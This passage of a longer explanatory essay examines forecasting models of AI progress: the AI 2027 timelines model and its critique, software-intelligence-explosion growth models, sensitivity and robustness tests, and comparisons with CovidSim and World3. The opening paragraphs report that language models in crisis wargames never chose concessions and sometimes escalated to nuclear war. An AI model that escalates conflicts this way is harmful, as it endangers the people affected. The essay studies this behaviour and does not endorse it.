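The rules of the game still influence the result. In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games but won six of eight with a deadline, where it escalated much further. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the whole cause. Three times a player's move became all-out nuclear war, but the model chose this deliberately only once. The other two times, a rule that simulates accidents replaced the model's choice with a more extreme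 one.

The prompt also affects how models behave. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a game about Greenland's sovereignty, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion. A simulation meant to show how an AI adviser would behave therefore needs to give the model the same instructions, tools and information the adviser would have. Even then, the model may behave differently in a game than in a real crisis.

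Another difficulty is that the AI systems in a simulation set several years ahead don't exist yet. Using a current model in their place assumes that later models will behave similarly. But in the race game, GPT-5.4-nano took far more risks than GPT-5-nano, an earlier model from the same company.

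## Growth models of AI progress: how the shape of a curve fixes the date

In a growth model, the designer chooses a measure of AI progress, a starting value, a rule for how fast the measure grows and a threshold. The model then calculates when the measure will reach the threshold, with no human or AI players involved. The doubling-time model in the first section is an example. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside the scenario *AI 2027*, presents a much larger one. Kokotajlo says the team settled on 2027 before finishing this model, based on general arguments and a cruder version of it, and then used the finished model mostly as a check. The model still drew closer criticism than the scenario did, much of it about a single rule for the shape of a curve.

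### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to forecast when the first "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. They measured progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the time horizon was doubling every few months. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time.

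The simpler of their two methods extends METR's trend. They put the doubling time at 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. This was mainly a compromise between the 7 months METR had measured for 2019 to 2025 and the 3.5 months it had measured since 2024 from only a few systems. They also had to guess the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland chose ten years of working time, with a range from one month to 1,200 years, while Jurkovic chose a month and a half. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies have better systems than they release. They then shortened the forecast to account for AI speeding up AI research along the way. The program drew most of these numbers at random from their ranges and repeated the calculation thousands of times.

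The program also needed a shape for the curve. Lifland gave a 45% probability to steady doubling, 45% to doublings that each take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to doublings that each take 10% more. Jurkovic's probabilities were 50%, 40% and 10%. Both got a median date in 2027.

### Why the target hardly matters

Let T be the time that the first doubling takes, and α the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T, T(1 − α), T(1 − α)² and so on, and the first n of them take

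(T/α)(1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

The part in brackets is always below 1, so any finite number of doublings takes less than T/α. With T = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, this limit is 45 months, when the time horizon becomes infinite. People in this debate call such growth "superexponential", although the word also covers many curves that outpace steady doubling but never reach infinity.

The table gives the waiting time in months for three distances, before adjusting for cost, unreleased systems or faster research. A working year is 2,000 hours.

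| Start and target | Doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter | Steady doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 37 | 73 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 46 | 45 | 207 |

Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the target shifts the forecast date by more than two years under steady doubling, but by about eight months on the accelerating curve. If Lifland had chosen a target of 100 years instead of ten, reaching it would take another 15 months under steady doubling and less than two and a half more months on the accelerating curve.

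The value of α matters much more. For Lifland's target, an α of 5% gives 51 months, 10% gives 37 and 15% gives 28. With α at one tenth, the ceiling is always ten times the assumed doubling time, much as the answer in the first section's small model was always six times its assumed doubling time. The times to reach distant targets all fall close to that ceiling. Someone who doubts the 10% therefore has little reason to believe a date from this half of the runs, however carefully the modellers chose the target.

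Lifland and Jurkovic stated the 10% rule, so a reader could have worked all this out, but they gave no equation and no reason for choosing 10% over 5% or 15%.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025 the computational physicist titotal examined the model's roughly 300 lines of code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One complaint was that the program drew the doubling time and the target at random but fixed α at 10% in every run. When a Reddit user changed the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, with a median of 2035.

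Lifland had already given α a range in an update dated May 2025, and this moved the median by only one month. But if a range has the old value near its middle, the earlier and later dates largely cancel out, so the small shift is little help in judging how the median would change if the middle value were wrong.

The program multiplied the speed of research on every curve by a factor that grew as AI improved, so even the "steady" doubling accelerated. In the critique, titotal also ran the model backwards, and this factor fell from 1.1 in 2025 to about 0.6 in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster in those years. With the research speed-up added, the accelerating curve was also far from METR's measurements of earlier systems.

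The most general objection came from fitting two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the modellers' own accelerating curve without the research speed-up. The second was an exponential whose exponent is a quadratic function of time, so that growth speeds up but never becomes infinite. Both fitted the data almost equally well, but by 2030 the predicted time horizon is infinite on the first curve and a few months on the second.

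The best fit for the first curve had a doubling time of 4.6 months and an α of 8.4%, close to the values that Lifland and Jurkovic had guessed. But the measurements couldn't show whether this was the right kind of curve, which is the problem of equifinality again. titotal drew six curves, each with a plausible reason for ignoring certain data points. The dates for a superhuman coder ranged from 2026 to 2035, except on a curve that levelled off at a time horizon of ten hours, where it never arrived.

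Lifland preferred the second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It estimates when AI will master RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for obstacles such as larger codebases and vaguer instructions. The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which put mastery in 2026. However, titotal noticed that the program never used this curve and instead used date ranges the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up did list these ranges, but a casual reader could easily have mistaken the forecasters' opinions for an extrapolation from past scores.

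### The modellers' reply

The modellers paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and admitted several mistakes. One was a bug that distorted the research speed-up. Lifland expected this factor to rise from 1.1 to 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrived, and had meant the gain above 1 to grow exponentially, from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway there, the factor should have been

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87

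But the code applied exponential growth to the whole factor, which gave √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06. This was a failure of verification. The backcast had exposed it, because the faulty formula falls below 1 when extended into the past, which would mean that AI tools once slowed researchers down.

Correcting the bug moved the median date by nine months. All the corrections together, including those Johnson prompted, moved Lifland's median on the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

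With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched the past much better, while steady doubling matched the earliest systems worse. The modellers conceded that the good match was largely luck, since they hadn't tried a backcast before publishing. They also cautioned against relying too much on backcasts, because METR's trend joins three different sets of tests and has few measurements.

They kept the accelerating curve and thought they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument relies on how the time horizon is defined, which depends on how long people take to do tasks. An AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite amount of progress can produce such an AI, the curve has to reach infinity at some point, which it can't do by doubling steadily.

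They also argued that later doublings need different skills. Moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks takes better planning and error correction, which carry over from one task to another. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues similarly that progress on software tasks with easily checked results is already well into the superexponential stage, because an AI that keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can work on a task of any length.

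These are reasonable arguments for a curve that eventually bends upwards, but they don't establish when it bends or by how much. Growth could stay close to steady until the time horizon reached several decades, in which case a superhuman coder would arrive at roughly the date that steady growth predicts. Lifland tried to check the curve by estimating how hard successive doublings would be, before working out what those estimates meant for the curve. They implied that it was too aggressive at short time horizons compared with long ones. The team kept it anyway because they found no equally simple curve that fitted Lifland's intuitions better.

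They had a good answer to the nanosecond test. In their view, the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under this rule, an AI with a time horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. But this only addresses the starting point, because from 15 minutes the curve still reaches every target within 45 months.

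The deepest disagreement was over whether to use such models at all. titotal objected to people basing life decisions on models with neither a strong conceptual justification nor a good match to existing data. The modellers replied that people can't avoid decisions that depend on the future of AI. A student who ignores AI when deciding whether to start law school is in effect assuming that it won't matter for years. The modellers argued that judgement combined with even a flawed model is better than judgement alone, and compared their work to war games about Taiwan, which armies run without expecting precise predictions.

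The exchange supports them in one respect, since nobody could have found the nine-month bug if the forecast had been only a hunch. It gives less support to the idea that the model improved the forecast. In April 2025 the two methods gave 2027 and 2028, but Lifland distrusted them and made an overall forecast of 2030. When the team revised the model that December, Lifland thought 2030 looked closer to the truth, so in this case judgement had corrected the model.

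### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both methods. It still extends METR's trend, but it measures progress in effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) instead of calendar time. With Lifland's central settings and the accelerating curve, the old model had predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031.

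About one of those five years came from new parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of the time horizon. Two came from a smaller modelled effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, one from slower projected growth in computing power and staff, and one from recognising that researchers need computing power for experiments. The AI Futures Project says better modelling changed its views more than new evidence about AI did.

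One of these changes corrected an assumption that the modellers didn't know they had made. The old model implied that if AI permanently doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast for ever, which meant that new ideas would never become harder to find. This assumption was built into the model's mechanics and no parameter represented it, so varying the parameters could not have revealed it.

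The new model has a setting for how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets. A value of 1 means that every doubling takes the same amount of effective compute, and the team's median estimate was 0.92. When Kokotajlo switched to steady doubling and left the other settings unchanged, the forecast date for the full automation of coding moved from 2029 to 2034. With steady doubling at the faster pace seen since 2024, about once every four months, the date was 2030. A reader who chose a value of 1 on the model's public website got 2042, presumably because the website's other settings differed from Kokotajlo's.

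So the choice of curve still moved the forecast date by five years or more, and that choice still rested mainly on the argument about infinite time horizons. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### When AI improves AI

The assumption about ideas has a precise form in a standard model of research, which the economist Charles Jones devised for whole economies. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then, in suitable units,

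dA/dt = A^(1−β) R^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. In the April 2025 model, β was in effect zero.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Replacing R with A and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

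(dA/dt)/A = A^(λ−β)

The software's growth rate rises as A rises only if r = λ/β is greater than 1. At r = 1 the growth rate stays constant, and below 1 it falls. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the accelerating case hyperbolic growth. Others call it a software intelligence explosion, because it involves no extra hardware.

As before, the doubling times form a geometric series. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, so the total time has an upper limit when r exceeds 1. The next table shows how long the software takes to become about a thousand times as efficient (ten doublings) if β = 1 and the first doubling takes four months.

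| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 23 months | 31 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 40 months | none |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 81 months | none |

Real software can't become infinitely efficient, so even at r = 1.2 growth would stop at some physical limit. But the table shows why people argue so much about whether r is slightly above or below 1.

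### What the estimates of r rest on

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, started one estimate for image-recognition software at about 3. But much of the past progress may have come from researchers designing algorithms for newly available hardware, which would not happen if the stock of computers were fixed. With a method that allows for this, efficiency doubled every 16 months instead of every 9, so Davidson cut the estimate to about 1.7. Improvements will also probably get harder to find at an increasing rate, which was a reason to lower it further.

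Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* turns such estimates into a simulation. It assumes that software could become between a million and ten thousand trillion times as efficient before reaching its limits, which is 6 to 16 years' worth of progress at a recent pace of tenfold a year. The program draws this number and the other parameters at random, so that each doubling within a parameter's range is equally likely. Two thirds of such draws would exceed 1 if r ranged from 1/2 to 4, but only one third would if it ranged from 1/4 to 2. The share of runs that end in an explosion therefore depends heavily on the range the modeller chooses for r.

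Better data would narrow the range, but the existing data are poor, as Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI show in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of r were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the margins of error were very wide. Counting papers on language also misses ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models rely on a technique called residual connections, which came largely from computer vision.

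Their second approach used OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. If software improves at a constant rate, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put the continuous annual growth rates at 1.1 for software, 1.3 for spending on computing and 0.85 for staff, and gave computing about two thirds of the weight:

r = 1.1 / (⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

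This value of r is so close to 1 that a small error in any input could put it on the other side. The figure of 1.1 for software corresponds to a threefold improvement each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls that too conservative and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. Putting tenfold into the same formula gives an r of 2.0, and the ends of the range give 0.6 and 3.4.

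A higher r may still not be enough, because researchers also need computers for experiments. Suppose research effort is K^(2/3) L^(1/3), where K is computing power and L is the number of researchers. Doubling L alone increases effort by 26%. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this assumption divides the effective r by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. Even the tenfold pace would give 0.67, and only the very top of the range would exceed 1.

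That formula makes a structural assumption about how well researchers can replace computers. If they are poor substitutes, the available computing power caps research effort, and no value of r can produce an explosion. If they are good substitutes, the penalty eventually disappears. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes good substitution one of two necessary conditions for an explosion, and its baseline estimate meets that condition. Ho and Whitfill's division by three, which determines the result of their calculation, is therefore open to dispute.

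The faster estimates of software progress have another weakness, because some algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A company that kept enlarging its training runs would therefore measure software progress even if it invented nothing. Those gains would run out on a fixed stock of computers, which is the situation people want to predict, so the r they measure today may be too high.

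The AI Futures Project faced the same uncertainty. In its April 2025 model of what follows full automation, each doubling of the speed of research took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. The December model instead estimated the pace from how quickly AI improves at choosing experiments. If nothing but that skill improved, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last in the central case, though doublings would get faster in 38% of runs. The project's central case changed from acceleration to slowdown in eight months, mainly because the project changed how it made the estimate. Growth in computing power could still make progress fast in the new model.

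Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the existing data will achieve little and that researchers should run experiments. One proposal is to give AI researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much they invent. The results would help show how far skilled work can make up for a shortage of computing power, which a simulation cannot establish from its own assumptions. The experiment would be expensive, and results from small budgets may not hold for the largest training runs.

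### GATE

*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model, adds investment to the loop. Improvements in chips and software become harder to find, as in the Jones model, but part of the extra output from automation pays for more AI. Growth in this model can therefore accelerate even if software alone would not produce an explosion.

GATE calculates what a benevolent planner, rather than companies, would invest to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time. By default, this planner foresees the future perfectly. Someone who knew for certain that AI would automate most work would start building data centres long before the profits appeared. This probably helps to explain the 23% growth for 2027 that Potlogea and Ho found hard to believe. Two of the optional additions they discussed weaken the assumption of perfect foresight by making the planner uncertain about automation or unaware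 of some of the benefits of research.

The date of full automation also depends on how much effective compute it requires. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE bases this requirement on comparisons with the human brain, as did an earlier model by Davidson, and GATE's median settings put artificial general intelligence in 2034. Users can change the requirement, but the list of tasks is fixed, so automation in the model never creates new kinds of work. GATE also leaves out the supply of training data.

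Davidson's model shows that new measurements can shift a predicted date by years without any change in the model's mechanics. With Davidson's original settings, it predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected, and with the newer figures the model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Nobody can yet use measurements to correct the model's requirement for full automation, because no AI system has met it.

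## Tests that need no new facts: varying, removing and replacing assumptions

Modellers can find out which assumptions a forecast depends on before they can check it against events. The easiest way is to change one input and run the model again. More demanding tests vary all the inputs together, remove a mechanism, or replace the whole model. These tests add no new facts, so they can't show that an assumption is true. But they can show that a forecast depends on a single guess, which an official would want to know before relying on the forecast.

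### Changing one input

One forecast from August 2026 is small enough to test by hand. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe a three-parameter model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. The model predicts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady pace:

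waiting time = D × log₂((U₁ − 1) ÷ (U₀ − 1))

Here D is the doubling time, U₀ is today's uplift and U₁ is the uplift an automated coder would provide. Kokotajlo's median estimates are D = 5 months, U₀ = 2 and U₁ = 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

| Input changed | Basis for the new value | Waiting time | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
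| None | Kokotajlo's medians | 21 months | May 2028 |
| U₁ = 32 | median in the full AI Futures Model | 25 months | September 2028 |
| D = 3.5 months | adjusted trend in surveys of Anthropic's staff | 15 months | November 2027 |
| U₀ = 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| U₀ = 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 months | April 2030 |

The definition of an automated coder makes little difference to this forecast. The input that matters most is today's uplift, meaning how much AI now helps programmers. Measuring that better would improve the forecast more than further argument about what an automated coder will be like.

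Changing one input at a time can mislead when its effect depends on another input. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and had also cut the time horizon that an automated coder needs from three years to one. If the doubling time stayed constant, the lower requirement would save 1.6 doublings, which take 8.7 months at the old rate and 6.3 at the new one. How much of the change came from the lower requirement therefore depends on which rate is used.

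### Dividing up the variance

A more thorough test gives every input a range, draws all the inputs at random, and works out how much of the output's variance each one accounts for. The usual measure is the first-order Sobol index. For an input X and an output Y, it is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

where E[Y | X] is the average output when X is fixed and everything else varies. An index of 0.8 means that learning the value of X would reduce the variance of the output by 80% on average.

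Take the uplift model again, with U₁ fixed at 17. Suppose that the doubling time is either 4 or 6 months and that today's uplift is either 3 or 1.125, with all four combinations equally likely. An uplift of 3 needs three more doublings and an uplift of 1.125 needs seven. The waiting times in months are:

| | Uplift today 3 | Uplift today 1.125 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time 4 months | 12 | 28 | 20 |
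| Doubling time 6 months | 18 | 42 | 30 |
| Average | 15 | 35 | 25 |

The four waiting times have a variance of 129. The average waiting times for the two doubling times are 20 and 30, which have a variance of 25, so the doubling time has an index of 25/129, or 0.19. The averages for the two uplifts have a variance of 100, so the uplift has an index of 0.78. The remaining 0.03 is an interaction, because a longer doubling time adds more to the wait when more doublings remain.

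These indices depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs as well as on the formula. If today's uplift could only be 1.5 or 2, its index would fall to 0.23 and the index of the doubling time would rise to 0.76. A modeller who is overconfident about an input will give it too narrow a range and so underestimate how much it matters.

### CovidSim

CovidSim is an agent-based model from Imperial College London that helped move the British government towards suppressing the coronavirus in March 2020. It places simulated people in households, schools, universities and workplaces, and infection spreads when they meet. In 2021 a team of computational scientists examined how uncertainty in the model's inputs affected the number of deaths it predicted.

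The model had 940 parameters. Many, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the coronavirus runs. With advice from Imperial's modellers, the team varied 60 in preliminary rounds and kept the 19 that had a noticeable effect. It then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two scenarios, one with strict rules about when to impose social distancing and close schools, the other with looser rules. Three inputs accounted for about half the variance in deaths in the strict scenario and two thirds in the looser one: the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious, the effectiveness of social distancing, and the delay before sick people isolated.

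Some of the other 921 parameters may still affect the results. The team never varied 880 of them, so the case for ignoring those rests on expert judgement.

Uncertainty also grew within the model. The team measured it by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which averaged 0.20 for the inputs. For the output it was about three times as high in the strict scenario (0.61) and twice as high in the loose one (0.39). Exponential growth makes this likely, since an epidemic that doubles eleven times instead of ten produces twice as many cases. Growth models of AI have the same property if the output is a level of capability. In the first section's small model, capability doubles every six months. If the true doubling time were 6.6 months, the threshold would arrive only 10% later, but capability after three years would be 31% lower. A forecast of when AI will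 reach a threshold can therefore look steadier than a forecast of what it will be able to do by a given date.

Imperial's published prediction for the strict scenario was 8,700 deaths. The new runs averaged roughly twice that, and a few gave five or six times as many. Even so, actual deaths in Britain were well above the predicted range. The loose scenario came closer but also fitted poorly, and in both scenarios the epidemic began too late. The team had not varied the mechanics, the infectiousness of the virus, or the rules for starting and stopping restrictions. Imperial's modellers had not claimed that their settings would match later deaths. But an official who saw the new range might easily have taken it for the full range of possibilities, when it covered only the uncertainty in 19 parameters.

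### Taking out a mechanism

Varying a model's parameters cannot show the effect of a mechanism that the modeller left out, and it may not reveal that a result depends on a mechanism that doesn't belong in the model. A direct test of that dependence is to remove the mechanism and see whether the result remains.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) compared two forecasts, made in November, of when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, meaning roughly an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers. The main model includes a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI. A simpler calculation left out this loop and extended the recent improvement in AI's research judgement along a straight line. The main model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched a recent estimate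 of how much AI was speeding up progress. The simpler calculation gave July or September.

The prediction of 2027 does not depend on further acceleration. However, the five to seven months between the two results don't isolate the loop's effect, because the main model also usually started from a higher level of research judgement. A proper removal test would have kept the starting level the same.

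Both calculations use METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, proposes that much of the speedup came from computing power for experiments instead. In a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, progress is 1.24 times as fast when this computing power grows at twice its usual rate and AI's help to researchers is held fixed.

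Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as they report. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them up to 12 times as fast, and Tadepalli had earlier used a figure of 7. But when OpenAI asked its researchers how much computing power or how many colleagues they would give up to keep the newest AI, their answers implied a factor of only about 1.3. With a factor of 1.3, Greenblatt's model estimates that overall progress is 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. If the two effects multiply, together they make progress about 1.4 times as fast. This is well below METR's central estimate but within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR said would not be surprising. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat larger than the OpenAI survey implies, so the two accounts may be closer than they look.

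### When different models agree

Replacing the whole model is the most demanding test. When the AI Futures Project did this in December 2025, its forecast for when coding would be fully automated moved by three to five years. In the race models, changing the rule for who wins was alone enough to overturn a claim about the dangers of public information. Such disagreements show that a result depends on the model's structure, but agreement between models is harder to interpret.

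The best-known answer comes from population biology, where Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, recommended studying the same question with several models that simplify nature in different ways. If they all lead to a similar result, it probably doesn't come from simplifications peculiar to any one of them. Levins summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

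Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement among models proves nothing unless one of them is true. If we know that one is true, whatever they all imply must also be true. If they are all false, they may agree because they share a mistake. Orzack and Sober also complained that robustness "lacks proper definition", and it is hard to say when two models count as independent. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* defends Levins by arguing that his method was never meant to guarantee true results.

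A more useful reply, from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, is that agreement among models is a reason to look for the structure they share. The conclusion is then that the models' common result will follow wherever that structure exists and nothing else interferes. Finding out whether the structure exists in a particular case requires observation.

Weisberg's main example concerns predators and their prey. Suppose there are V prey and P predators. The prey multiply at a rate r, and the predators eat E of them per month. Each prey eaten supports b new predators, and predators die at a rate m. In a steady state, births balance deaths in both populations, so rV = E and bE = mP. Together these give

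V/P = m/(br)

If a poison kills both species at a rate q, the ratio of prey to predators rises to (m + q)/(b(r − q)). With r = 0.5, m = 0.2, b = 0.1 and q = 0.1, it goes from 4 to 7.5. Spraying a field can therefore help the pest relative to the insects that eat it.

The result does not depend on E, so models with very different assumptions about how predators hunt will all give it. But these models all assume that the predators eat only this prey. Anyone applying the result to a real field should check that assumption, and adding twenty more models with new hunting rules would not test it.

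### Three methods inside one model

The AI Futures Model needs a figure for how much effective compute an automated coder would require, which nobody can measure yet. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated it in three ways. They extended the trends in time horizons (as before) and in coding uplift, and they extended the leading AI company's revenue to a level they thought would go with an automated coder. The three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", and the AI Futures Project called the agreement a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness.

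Each method uses different data to produce one figure for the same model, which turns that figure into a date using the same projections of computing power, staff and software progress. Halstead mentioned that these projections were rough and that nobody had updated them since December. An error in them would move all three dates in the same direction.

The same people also chose the inputs for all three methods. They write that they may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views", although they did their best not to look at results while choosing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters.

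They had a lot of room for such a bias. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they expected a slowdown and used five- to sevenfold. If an automated coder required a hundred times today's revenue, this choice would lengthen the wait from 24 months to between 28 and 34. In the uplift model, the survey figures (an uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months) would have given 9 months instead of 21. There were good reasons for both adjustments, since rapid revenue growth rarely lasts and employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them. But a forecaster who already expected an automated coder in about 2028 would have found those reasons easy to accept.

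The final forecasts also suggest that who made the forecast mattered more than which method they used. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Part of this gap comes from adjustments each forecaster made after running the model.

Agreement between methods is stronger evidence for a date when they would rarely agree on a wrong one. Suppose that a date has a 50% chance of being about right, and that three methods agree 60% of the time when it is. If they would agree on a wrong date only 5% of the time, their agreement raises the chance that the date is right to 92%. If shared assumptions would make them agree on a wrong date half the time, their agreement raises it only to 55%. The August agreement looks closer to the second case.

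It is more informative when read in Weisberg's way. The three methods share the assumptions that effective compute will keep growing fast and that AI's usefulness for coding will keep rising with it. If both hold, an automated coder arrives within a few years whichever measure is used. This answers a legitimate worry about the earlier version of the model, which relied entirely on time horizons.

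The agreement did not rule out errors elsewhere in the model. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its rate without AI. The August forecasts combined all three methods, and even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the probability of this much acceleration by November below 4%.

### Looking for policies instead of a forecast

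When defensible models disagree, an official may not need to choose between them. In 1993 Steven Bankes of RAND coined the term "exploratory modelling" for running a model under many combinations of assumptions and treating each run as an experiment on what would follow if those assumptions were true. Robert Lempert and others at RAND turned this into a method for choosing policies, called robust decision making. Analysts try each policy under every set of assumptions, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and revise it to cope with them.

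They often measure how badly a policy does by its regret, which is the difference between its loss and the smallest loss that any available policy would have produced in the same circumstances. Suppose a government is considering an agency to test advanced AI systems, and it puts the losses (in arbitrary units) as follows:

| Policy | Loss if an automated coder arrives before 2029 | Loss if it arrives later | Largest regret |
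|---|---|---|---|
| Build a full agency now | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Wait | 20 | 2 | 16 |
| Build a small agency that can expand quickly | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The small agency isn't the best choice in either case, but its largest regret is lower than that of any other option. It also has the lowest average loss whenever the probability of an early arrival is between one seventh and one half. Officials who disagree about the date may well agree that the probability is in that range. If they don't, they at least know which disagreement affects the choice of policy. In August, Kokotajlo put the probability above one half and Lifland put it below, so with these losses they would have chosen different policies.

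The results can still be circular, because the designer chooses the policies, losses and futures in the table. A policy that nobody lists cannot come out best. Judging policies by their largest regret also gives a lot of influence to whoever adds the most extreme future. Robust decision making reduces this problem by reporting the conditions under which a policy fails and leaving officials to judge how plausible those conditions are. But if every run is built on the assumption that an agency's tests will detect dangerous systems, adding more runs will not show what happens when the tests miss one.

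### Preventing tuning

Modellers can defeat all these tests by adjusting the inputs until they like the answer. The simplest safeguard is to write down the parameters, with reasons, before running the model. Kokotajlo reports choosing the August forecast's parameters before calculating the result. This is good practice, but it gives limited protection in a model this simple, because anyone who enters a doubling time of five months and expects about four doublings knows roughly what the answer will be. It would be safer to have different people estimate each input without knowing the other values. Kokotajlo instead set the doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

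Modellers can also publish every version they ran, including those they rejected. Readers could then see whether the modellers stopped making changes when the result matched their expectations.

Fixing the inputs also proved useful in November. Because the August distributions were already public, Lifland and colleagues could calculate how surprising METR's estimate was, and they could not quietly widen the ranges to make it look expected. They kept the old distributions and selected the runs that matched the new estimate. When they also required runs to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later. This selection uses outside information, so it isn't objectionable tuning. But it is only as good as the estimate, and if Tadepalli is right about computing power for experiments, they selected the wrong runs.

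The strongest safeguard is for an outside team to rebuild the model. Even rerunning the original program can be difficult. The scientists who tested CovidSim reproduced Imperial's published results exactly on one cloud computing service, but not on an ordinary Linux machine. A team that writes its own program from the published description will find steps that the description left out, and may also find errors, as titotal did by examining the code of the *AI 2027* timelines model. But if the team copies the equations, it will also copy any mistaken structural assumption. To test the structure, the team should receive only the question and the data, and choose its own mechanics before seeing the original answer.

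## The Limits to Growth model after fifty years

Outsiders have been rebuilding, rerunning and criticising World3 for more than fifty years, so its history shows how much such work can establish. World3 is the system dynamics model behind *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens. Jay Forrester, the engineer who invented system dynamics, had sketched an earlier version after a meeting of the Club of Rome, a group of scientists, industrialists and officials worried about the world's future. The book, which sold about ten million copies, concluded that if growth continued along existing lines, population and industry would probably peak within a hundred years and then fall steeply.

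### How World3 produces a collapse

World3 has five sectors: population, agriculture, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, translated the program line by line and found about 150 equations. Only 33 describe stocks and flows, which have to balance. For example, population can change only through births and deaths. The other equations carry information between the parts of the model and can take almost any form. The program also needs more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values.

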